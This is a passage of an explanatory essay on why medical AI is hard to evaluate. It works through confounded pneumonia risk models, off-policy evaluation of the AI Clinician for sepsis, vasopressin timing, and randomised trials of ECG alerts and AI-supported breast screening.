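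This explanation is plausible, but the 46 variables can't confirm it because they don't include intensive care. Doctors may also have admitted people with mild pneumonia more readily if they had asthma. That would lower the death rate of asthmatic inpatients even if intensive care made no difference.

### How an accurate model sends the wrong patients home

The following numbers are invented. Of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 have asthma, and doctors send nearly all of those to intensive care.

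| | Asthma | No asthma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of death without intensive care | 25% | 12% |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 6% | 5% |
| Share who receive intensive care | 95% | 10% |
| Recorded death rate | 7.0% | 11.3% |

The recorded death rate for patients with asthma is 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 25%, or 7.0%. Asthma doubles the risk of death for patients who don't get intensive care, yet in the records patients with asthma die less often than other patients. This distortion, called confounding by treatment, arises when patients who differ in risk also receive different care.

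A model that predicts 7.0% for asthmatic patients and 11.3% for the others will be right on new patients from the same hospitals. A model that gave asthmatic patients their untreated risk of 25% would look badly wrong. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model scores better on the test set by learning the misleading pattern. He considers such a model good for a health insurer, which presumably wants to know what will happen under usual care, but not for deciding treatment.

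Suppose a hospital uses the model to send low-risk patients home, and patients are as safe at home as in an ordinary ward. The asthmatic patients would lose intensive care, and 250 of them would die instead of about 70. More records wouldn't correct this error, because it comes from confounding rather than chance.

Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which fails here. The problem is common. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) note in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that most prediction models come from data in which some patients had already received the treatment that the model is meant to guide.

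One response is to use models that people can read and correct. Caruana and colleagues reanalysed the 14,199 patients with a model that adds up the values from a separate graph for each risk factor and a few graphs for pairs of factors. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so it was readable without being less accurate. It found the asthma pattern again, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can correct the model by deleting or redrawing the graphs for such factors.

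This repair works only if the expert is right. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors believed, but a real discovery would stand out for the same reason. In 1988, many cardiologists would have mistakenly "repaired" a model that linked encainide to higher death rates. If experts correct every surprising pattern, the model can't reveal their mistakes, and their judgment again limits it, as described in the first section.

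### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians describe the problem by giving each patient two possible outcomes, Y₁ with the treatment and Y₀ without it. The effect on that patient is Y₁ − Y₀, but the hospital sees only one of the two outcomes. If an asthmatic patient survives in intensive care, nobody can find out whether she would have survived on an ordinary ward.

A Go engine can return to the position before move 37 and try P10 in one game and P7 in another, thousands of times. Doctors can't return a patient to the day of admission, so they have to compare different patients, who may have had different risks from the start:

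death rate of treated − death rate of untreated = (average Y₁ − average Y₀, both among the treated) + (average Y₀ among the treated − average Y₀ among the untreated).

Here Y is 1 for a death and 0 for survival. The first bracket is the effect of treatment on the patients who received it. The second is the difference in risk that would have existed anyway. In the invented example, 5.5% of the 1,850 patients in intensive care die, compared with 12.1% of the other 8,150. Without intensive care, 18.7% of the 1,850 would have died. In percentage points, the equation becomes

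−6.6 = −13.2 + 6.6,

so intensive care looks only half as effective as it is. Random assignment, as in CAST, makes the second bracket zero on average.

### Cancers that nobody looked for

The pneumonia records at least showed whether each patient left hospital alive, but a cancer may enter the records only if a doctor orders a biopsy. If a model flags a patient who never had a biopsy, the records can't show whether the model was right.

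Lakkaraju and colleagues study this in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where a court can only find out whether a defendant would return for trial if the judge releases him. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour says the core difficulty is having to evaluate a system with data collected under the decisions it is supposed to improve.

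Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial remedy called contraction, which uses the fact that some decision-makers say yes more often than others. Applied to biopsies, with invented numbers, it would work like this:

1. Two doctors each see 1,000 patients, and chance decides which patient sees which doctor.
2. Dr A orders 200 biopsies. Dr B orders 100 and finds 40 cancers.
3. A researcher takes Dr A's 200 patients, whose results are all known, and keeps the 100 with the highest risk according to the model.
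4. If 50 of those 100 have cancer, the model has chosen better than Dr B with the same number of biopsies.

The comparison is fair even if the doctors noticed symptoms that the model can't see, but only if the two groups of patients are alike. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) note that patients are often assigned to doctors at random or nearly so, for instance because of rotating shifts. Assignment isn't random if the hospital sends its most difficult cases to Dr A. The model can choose only among patients whom Dr A already suspected of having cancer. If it detects a warning sign that no doctor knows about, the patients with that sign may be among the 800 without a biopsy, and it gets no credit for them.

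*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) offers another remedy, using the experts' consistency to fill some of the gaps. If almost every doctor would decide against a biopsy for a certain kind of patient, for example, the researcher could count such patients as healthy. This assumes that experts are right when they agree, so it again uses their opinion as a reference label. The paper also argues that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the data include everything the experts saw. These corrections typically give extra weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones, and there may be no such patients.

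Hospitals could instead test a random sample of patients whom doctors would not normally test. That is reasonable for a blood test but hard to justify for a biopsy, which can injure a healthy person.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Putting a model into use changes the outcomes again. In the invented pneumonia example, the hospital would eventually notice its mistake, because the model predicted that 7% of asthmatic patients would die and 25% did. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can also harm patients while its predictions appear to get better.

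Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital has been giving it to everyone and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that uses tumour growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months, then treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped giving radiotherapy to the patients it was helping. The table adds invented numbers for 100 patients in each group.

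| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the deaths are in the group the model had already predicted would do worse. Doctors do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which helps doctors avoid aggressive treatment when a patient's outlook is poor.

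Their proof covers a simple setting. The hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups by a single yes-or-no feature, and the new rule treats one group and not the other. The mix of patients stays the same, and neither group's outcome is certain. If the new rule treats the group with the better outlook and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC can't fall. The rule still harms the other group if it withdraws a treatment that was helping them.

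In this setting, a change in the AUC can be good or bad news:

| New rule | Treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

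The last row includes the ordinary case of a new treatment for high-risk patients. If the treatment works, these patients die less often, the model's predictions separate them less well from low-risk patients, and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. Simulations with ordinary treatment effects also produced harmful models whose AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. The proof doesn't cover models with many features or hospitals that already treated some patients and not others, as the pneumonia hospitals did.

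Hospitals can also check calibration, or whether a model's predicted percentages match actual outcomes. The model in the radiotherapy example would fail, because it gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because it either left every group's treatment unchanged or changed treatment only where that made no difference. A useful model must therefore lose its calibration. The direction of the error suggests whether patients are doing better or worse than before, but other changes at the hospital could have caused the error.

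### What causal methods have to assume

Statisticians have developed methods that can estimate the unseen outcome from ordinary records, but each method needs an assumption that can't be fully checked against those records.

The most common method, adjustment, compares treated and untreated patients who look alike in the records. It assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. It also works only if some patients of every kind received each treatment. In the invented pneumonia example, 50 asthmatic patients didn't go to intensive care. If their doctors chose them at random, 12 or 13 die, and adjustment correctly puts the untreated risk at about 25%. But suppose the doctors kept them out because they looked well, and nobody wrote that down. Then perhaps only three die, which is 6%, the same as in intensive care, and adjustment would suggest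 that intensive care doesn't help asthmatic patients. When doctors make a series of decisions, as in treating sepsis, the assumption about the records has to hold for every decision.

A second method uses differences between doctors, as contraction does, to estimate a treatment's effect. If chance assigns patients to two doctors, one of whom uses intensive care more often, a difference in deaths between the two groups of patients may reveal the effect of intensive care. This assumes that the doctors' habits affect survival only through intensive care, so the doctor who uses it more can't also be better at choosing antibiotics. It usually also assumes that this doctor would send to intensive care every patient the other doctor would. Even then, the method reveals the effect only for patients whom the doctors would treat differently. If every doctor would treat a patient the same way, the records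 contain no example of the alternative, so the method can't evaluate a medical move 37, a treatment that no doctor would choose.

Randomising patients between home and hospital would avoid these assumptions, but Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They proposed randomising doctors instead, so that only some had access to the model's predictions. If those doctors' patients did as well as the others and more of them stayed at home, that would support using the model. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend essentially the same design as the best test of whether a model is safe to use. This design works even if nobody knows how doctors decide whom to treat.

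In such a trial, a doctor could still admit an asthmatic patient whom the model recommended sending home. This protects patients, but as a result the trial may hardly test the recommendations that doctors find absurd.

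## Sepsis: judging treatments from the records of other treatments

The pneumonia models only predicted deaths. A program closer to AlphaGo would choose treatments step by step and learn from which patients survived. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere published such a program, called the AI Clinician, for sepsis, a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. They estimated that its treatment choices were better than the doctors', although nobody had yet treated a patient on its advice.

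Sepsis often causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors can raise it by giving intravenous fluid or vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can do harm, and experts disagree about how much of each treatment to give and when.

### How the AI Clinician learned

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built the program from 17,083 intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 stays elsewhere in the United States. They worked as follows:

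1. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 facts, such as blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted similar steps into 750 groups, called states. A patient moves from state to state much as a Go game moves from position to position.
3. They divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, from none to very high, which gives 25 possible actions.
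4. They counted how often each action had led from one state to another, leaving out anything seen fewer than five times.
5. They set a reward of +100 for a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 for one who had died, with nothing in between.
6. The program then calculated which action in each state led to the highest expected reward.

The researchers did this 500 times with different groupings of the patients. They kept the version that looked best on Boston patients it hadn't learned from, then evaluated it on the other hospitals' records. Those records didn't include survival at 90 days, so the researchers used deaths in hospital instead. The estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's.

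If we ignore a small discount for later rewards, a value of V corresponds to a death rate of (100 − V)/200, which is about 8% for the AI Clinician. 16.4% of these patients actually died in hospital, so the estimate implies that the program would have prevented about half the deaths. On average, the program recommended less fluid than the doctors gave. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time.

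The university's announcement, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, says the system learned from about 100,000 patients. That number includes the patients used for testing, and each version of the system learned from about 13,700.

### Importance sampling

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one strategy to estimate how well a new strategy would do. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the new strategy.

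Suppose doctors give a drug to 20 of 100 similar patients, chosen at random, and a new strategy would give it to all 100. The 20 treated patients have to represent all 100, so each gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the other 80 get a weight of 0. If 2 of the 20 die, the method estimates 2 × 5 = 10 deaths per 100 patients under the new strategy.

When treatment takes several steps, the weights for the steps multiply:

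w = [new(a₁|s₁) / doctors(a₁|s₁)] × … × [new(a_T|s_T) / doctors(a_T|s_T)].

Here s is the patient's state at each step and a is the action the doctor took. The numerator is the probability that the new strategy would choose that action in that state, and the denominator is the probability that doctors would. If R is the patient's reward, the estimate for N patients is

value of the new strategy = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N.

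With enough records, this estimate is correct on average if doctors sometimes choose the new strategy's action and the states include everything that influenced both treatment and survival. Komorowski and colleagues used a variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which makes it slightly biased but much less erratic.

The difficulty is the number of steps. If the new strategy picks one action in each state, and doctors pick the same one half the time at each of 10 steps, the chance that a patient's whole treatment matches is

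(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

That leaves about 17 of the 17,083 patients. If 3 of them died, the estimated death rate would be 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 43%. Only about 3 of the 3,417 Boston patients held back for testing would match.

The researchers reduced this problem only slightly by assuming that the AI Clinician takes its preferred action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time, so that no record has a weight of exactly zero. In the example, if both the doctors and the program spread their remaining choices evenly over the other 24 actions, a single mismatch cuts a record's weight by a factor of 99, and the mismatched records together would add only about 10% to the total weight.

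AlphaGo Zero never faced this shortage because each new network played its own games, so all 400 games in a test were evidence of how it would play. Finding 400 matching records in the sepsis example would take 409,600 patients. If the new strategy agreed with doctors only one time in ten at each step, it would take four trillion, which is more people than have ever lived. Importance sampling therefore works best for strategies close to what doctors already do, and worst for treatments that, like AlphaGo's move 37, experts would rarely choose.

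### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Unlike in the example, treatments in real records don't match the program's choices at random. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a similar program on the same Boston database, with 750 states and 25 actions, and counted the test patients whose treatment matched its choices throughout. Komorowski and two of his co-authors on the AI Clinician also co-wrote this paper, so these criticisms came partly from the people who built the AI Clinician.

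| Strategy | Matching patients | Average length of their stay, in four-hour steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctors' actual treatment | 3,855 | 13 |
| Always the doctors' most common action | 167 | 6 |
| The learned strategy | 25 | 3.7 |

The 25 patients had unusually short stays, because a treatment with fewer steps has fewer chances to depart from the strategy. In theory, a long stay that matched the strategy would get a very large weight, to represent all the long stays that didn't. When the data contain no such stay, the estimate depends on short stays, from which doctors can learn little about patients who are ill for days.

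Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to another group of critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that they had excluded rare treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the program's choice. Excluding rare treatments was sensible, and it means there is some evidence about most of the individual recommendations. But if only 5% of decisions match at each step, just one patient in 8,000 follows the strategy for three steps in a row.

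### Why giving no drugs scored well

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the other critics, Jeter, Josef and colleagues, noted an odd result in the original paper. The original researchers had also evaluated a strategy of never giving anyone fluid or vasopressors, and in most of the 500 versions it scored higher than the doctors. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' tests, it even outscored the learned strategy.

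The only records that match a strategy of withholding both treatments belong to patients who received neither, mostly because they were less ill. These patients tend to survive, and the method attributes their survival to the strategy. Komorowski and colleagues accept this explanation but deny that it applies to the AI Clinician, which recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. Their argument shows that the program wasn't just withholding treatment, but not that the patients whose treatment matched its advice were typical. In a similar experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, the matching patients were not typical.

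As a second kind of evidence, the original paper reported that patients whose doses were closest to the AI Clinician's recommendations had the lowest death rate, and that deaths rose as doses moved further above or below those recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own program and found the same U-shaped curve. They also got U-shaped curves for a strategy that chose doses at random and for one that gave no treatment. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

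This happens because sicker patients get higher doses and die more often. Most of the dose levels are also close to zero on the scale of the graph, so almost any strategy seems to recommend a low dose, and the patients whose doses were far from it are the very ill ones. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues add that the graph averages the differences over a patient's whole stay, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counts as a perfect match.

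All these estimates are also confounded if doctors act on something that isn't in the records. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes how Oberst and Sontag showed this effect in a computer simulation of sepsis. They hid each patient's blood sugar and diabetes from the learning program. Off-policy evaluation rated the learned strategy highly, but it did poorly when they ran it on the simulated patients. Researchers who have only the records of real patients can do the off-policy evaluation but can't run the strategy to check the result.

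Komorowski and colleagues generated 2.5 million virtual patients from their model and simulated treating them as the doctors would have. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This close agreement tests the model only under the doctors' treatment, so the model could still be wrong about the effects of a change in care, as the pneumonia models could. Gottesman and colleagues found that such a model can fail badly. Under their scoring, a strategy that saved everyone would have been worth about 50 if stays had kept their usual length, but their model estimated the learned strategy's value at about 70.

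### Coarse states and late rewards

Unlike a Go position, which contains everything a player needs to know, a sepsis state is a rough summary that depends on how the researchers group patients. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same patients into 100 states five times, with a different random starting point each time. The later runs recommended the same treatments as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement with the first run fell to 14%.

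Such disagreement means that a patient's recommended dose can depend on an arbitrary technical choice. It doesn't prove that any of the strategies is bad, since several treatments may work equally well. In the original AI Clinician paper, Komorowski and colleagues kept the chosen strategy but estimated the doctors' habits from 500 different groupings. The program's estimated advantage was clear in 66.4% of them, meaning that the 95% limits didn't overlap.

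Averaging the data over four-hour steps causes another problem. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, the average for those four hours may look normal. Jeter and colleagues warn that the program could then learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is coarse and call it a first compromise between the available data and how quickly patients change.

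Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, with one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. It also scored better than the doctors. But they found a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the program advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues object that this was a different model, trained on a small part of the data, and that one hand-picked patient proves nothing. The patient's real doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests they had a reason that isn't in the records. The example shows that a program with a high estimated value can still give advice that looks dangerous, though it isn't evidence about the AI Clinician.

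Jeter and colleagues blame this partly on the reward, which comes only at the end and ignores blood pressure along the way. On this point the AI Clinician's developers have the better medical argument. They cite trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels did not improve survival and sometimes reduced it. Similarly, in the CAST trial, drugs that suppressed abnormal heart rhythms after a heart attack increased deaths.

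The late reward still makes evaluation harder. With only one result per stay, researchers can't tell which of a dozen decisions saved a patient, so they need records in which the whole course of treatment matches the one they are evaluating. AlphaGo Zero also learned from one result per game, but it could play millions of games to find out which moves mattered.

The two groups also disagreed about what should count as a mistake. Jeter and colleagues argued that the program was unnecessary for the nearly two-thirds of patients who had received no vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this treats doctors as the gold standard, when a program might find that some of those patients should have had the drug. They are right that agreement with doctors can't show whether those patients should have had it, but their records can't show this either. They describe the program as a proof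 of concept that needs testing in patients.

### When to start vasopressin

A later study avoided several of these problems by addressing a narrower question. Doctors usually treat septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, with the vasopressor norepinephrine, and may add a second, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival with shorter-term measures such as blood pressure. They trained it on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, and the main tests used data from 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

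The program recommended vasopressin for 87% of those patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also tended to recommend starting the drug earlier, when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. Using importance sampling, the researchers estimated that the program's reward was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. They also compared hours in which doctors' actions matched the program's advice with hours in which they didn't, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Matching the advice was associated with lower odds of death, but the result depended on how they set up the analysis.

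| Analysis | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Pittsburgh hospitals, also adjusted for differences between units and hospitals | 0.87 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Less weight on later rewards | 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.11 |
| Two-hour steps | Not significant | |
| Equal weight for each part of the reward | Not significant | |

The researchers also calculated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the main result entirely. For a risk ratio RR above 1, this number, the E-value, is

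E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio fairly well. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, and its inverse is 1.11, which gives an E-value of 1.46, matching the published figure. A factor that made patients 46% more likely to die and 46% more likely to receive care that differed from the advice could therefore account for the whole effect. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. The data did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors had dealt with it, and either might have an effect that large.

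Randomised trials give less reason for optimism. In the largest trial described in *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, vasopressin did not improve survival among 778 patients overall, though fewer of the less severely ill patients died on the drug. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, cites a combined risk ratio of 0.95 for vasopressin and related drugs, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, and advises caution because the 2025 study found a larger benefit. But the trials don't contradict that study, because they mostly tested whether to give the drug, not when to start it for each patient.

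The study makes earlier vasopressin worth testing. It doesn't establish that the program makes better decisions than doctors, as the intensive-care specialist Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician in *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*.

### Tests with doctors and patients

Some researchers have tested how doctors respond to such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment that showed doctors the AI Clinician's suggestions for 24 patient scenarios. Such an experiment can show whether advice changes prescriptions, but not whether the new prescriptions save lives. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports a similar experiment with critical care physicians. It counted the treatment that experts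 had rated highest as the best one in each case, so its scores can't show whether another treatment would have been better, a limit described in the first section.

A large trial has tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, which was to give less fluid and more vasopressor. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock and analysed 963 of them. One group received restricted fluid and early vasopressors, and the other received more fluid first. Over 24 hours the first group got about 1.1 litres less fluid, and 87% of them received vasopressors, compared with 68% of the second group.

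The median patient in each group spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 days fewer to 2.7 days more. Fluid in the lungs was less common with restricted fluid (0.6% against 5.0%). Moving every patient in shock towards the AI Clinician's average doses is therefore unlikely to produce the large benefit that the 2018 estimate implied. The program might still help by choosing the right patients for each treatment, which this trial didn't test. It was also meant for patients with milder sepsis.

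Other trials address the timing of vasopressin. Power's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock* lists one that randomises clusters of patients instead of individuals and later switches each cluster to the other approach. Find Trial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic that compares the two timings and uses software to alert doctors when a patient qualifies. These trials can show whether starting earlier helps on average, but the program's hour-by-hour advice needs its own trial. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses their program at the bedside.

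Such a trial would be large but feasible. About 41% of the patients in the 2025 study's external tests died in hospital, and an odds ratio of 0.81 would reduce that to about 36%. Detecting this difference would take about 1,500 patients in each group, by the formula from the first section. The Cleveland pilot plans to enrol 300 patients in total, according to Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*.

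## ECG alerts and breast screening: AI tested in randomised trials

The sepsis programs still need a trial in patients, but a few other medical AI systems have been tested in one. Such a trial works much like a Stockfish test. Researchers randomly choose which patients' doctors get help from the system, so the two groups are comparable. If the researchers count deaths, as in CAST, no expert has to judge the result. The trial can therefore show that usual care was worse than it could have been, even if every doctor was satisfied with it.

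Even with randomisation, results are slow and expensive to get, and researchers can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting condition. Perhaps for these reasons, they have rarely counted deaths. Topol reports in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the first 88 randomised trials of medical AI had reducing deaths as its main goal. Most measured outcomes that appear sooner, such as whether doctors found more colon polyps.

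### Text messages about high-risk patients

A trial at two hospitals in Taiwan changed this. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a neural network that reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the patient's risk of dying. The trial included 39 doctors and 15,965 of their patients. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the researchers randomised each patient separately, so the same doctor could have patients in both groups.

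For about half the patients, only doctors evaluated the ECG. For the others, doctors could also see the network's report and received a text message within minutes if the risk was high, according to the American Stroke Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023). A risk score counted as high if it exceeded 95% of scores in an earlier, healthier population. About 10% of the hospital patients scored that high.

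Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast patients died in the two groups, was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99. The alerts may have cut the death rate by as little as 1% or as much as 30%.

The network should have helped mainly the patients it sent alerts about, and the results fit this. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90), and Topol puts the difference at seven deaths per 100 patients. With about 800 such patients in each group, that is 56 deaths, the same as the difference in the whole trial (0.7% of about 8,000 patients). If the alert group had been healthier by luck, its low-risk patients would probably have done better too.

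It is less clear how the alerts saved lives. According to Veeva's *Applying an Artificial Intelligence Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, doctors received a message that the patient was at high risk of death, with a request to "intensively attend to patient's conditions". The message didn't recommend a treatment. Lin and colleagues found that high-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care. Their rate of cardiac death was 0.2%, against 2.4% in the control group, but those rates represent only about 2 deaths against 19, and the gap between them accounts for less than a third of the seven-point difference.

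The trial's design may also have exaggerated the benefit of giving every patient the alerts. Each doctor could treat patients from both groups, so an alert might have drawn attention, or the last intensive-care bed, away from a control patient who needed it just as much. Randomising doctors instead would reduce this problem, but with only 39 doctors, chance would have a larger effect on the result. Several of the researchers may profit from sales of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals, though it is hard to see how this could bias a count of deaths.

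The control group also let Lin and colleagues check the network's predictions in patients whose doctors had not seen them. This mattered because doctors who act on a model's predictions can change its measured accuracy, as in the radiotherapy example.

### Patients needed and games needed

A trial with 80% power to detect a fall in deaths from 4.3% to 3.6% needs

n = 7.84 × (0.043 × 0.957 + 0.036 × 0.964) / 0.007² ≈ 12,100 patients in each group,

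or about 24,300 in total. The Taiwanese trial had two-thirds of that number. If the true death rates were exactly the ones it measured, a trial of its size would find a significant difference only about 62% of the time. Trials that succeed with such odds tend to overestimate the effect, like the lucky Stockfish changes that pass their tests, so a repeat of this trial would more likely find a smaller benefit than a larger one.

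Detecting a difference of 0.7 percentage points, or about five Elo points, takes even more repetitions in chess. The formula for games gives 40,000 if there are no draws. But a single processor core can play that many fast games in two weeks, and a hundred cores can do it in a few hours. The trial had to wait 90 days for each patient's result.

| Difference to detect | Trials needed |
| --- | --- |
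| ECG alerts lower deaths from 4.3% to 3.6% | 24,300 patients |
| A chess program scores 50.7% against an equal's 50% | 40,000 games |
| A better version of the ECG network lowers deaths from 3.6% to 3.5% | 1,070,000 patients |

The last row is the medical equivalent of a typical Stockfish improvement, such as the one that took 782,800 games to test. No hospital could recruit a million patients each time a programmer adjusts a network, so developers of medical AI have to choose most improvements by another measure, such as accuracy on old records.

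A better design can greatly reduce the number of patients a trial needs. About nine in ten of the patients in Taiwan never had a high-risk ECG, so they added noise but could hardly benefit. If researchers randomised only high-risk patients, and the alerts reduced deaths among them from 23% to 16%, which roughly fits the published figures, they would need about 500 patients in each group. Finding these 1,000 patients would require ECGs from about 10,000, still less than half of 24,300. Fishtest's unbalanced openings reduce the number of games needed for a similar reason.

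### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening uses X-ray images (mammograms) to find cancers early in women without symptoms. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examined each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace some of this work. A program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

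The researchers published their results in stages, since some outcomes took much longer to appear than others.

| Date | Stage | With AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 to December 2022 | Women randomised and analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| 2023 | Cancers found per 1,000, first 80,033 women | 6.1 (5.4 to 6.9) | 5.1 (4.4 to 5.8) |
| After 2023 | Cancers found per 1,000, full trial | 6.4 | 5.0 |
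| January 2026 | Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the 2023 figures. The ratio of the two groups' detection rates was then 1.2, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.5, so the difference was at the edge of what chance could explain. Radiologists raised false alarms for 1.5% of women in both groups.

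The clearest early result was the reduced workload. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), the 2023 publication reported 44% fewer readings, the reduction one would expect if about 88% of mammograms went to one radiologist instead of two. This result needed no follow-up because readings can be counted as they happen.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the full detection figures, which amount to 29% more cancers found with AI than without.

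### Why finding more cancers isn't yet a benefit

The number of cancers found is a surrogate outcome, like the extra heartbeats in CAST. Finding a cancer earlier helps only if earlier treatment works better. Some small cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Doctors call finding one of these overdiagnosis, and a woman who has surgery for one is harmed without any benefit.

Researchers also can't tell from the cancers found at screening what the radiologists missed. A missed cancer stays out of the records until it causes symptoms or a later screening finds it. The researchers therefore waited two years to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. These include cancers that the radiologists overlooked and fast-growing ones that started after the screening.

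Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). They had designed the trial to show that AI wasn't much worse, meaning a rate no more than 20% higher. The interval's upper limit, 18% higher, is just inside that margin, so the trial succeeded. But it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, and a press release on ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, overstates the result by saying that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. Proving a 12% reduction would take about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as the trial had.

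Multiplying the published rates by the group sizes gives the approximate number of cancers.

| | With AI | Two radiologists | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found at screening | 339 | 264 | +75 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | −11 |
| Total | 421 | 357 | +64 |

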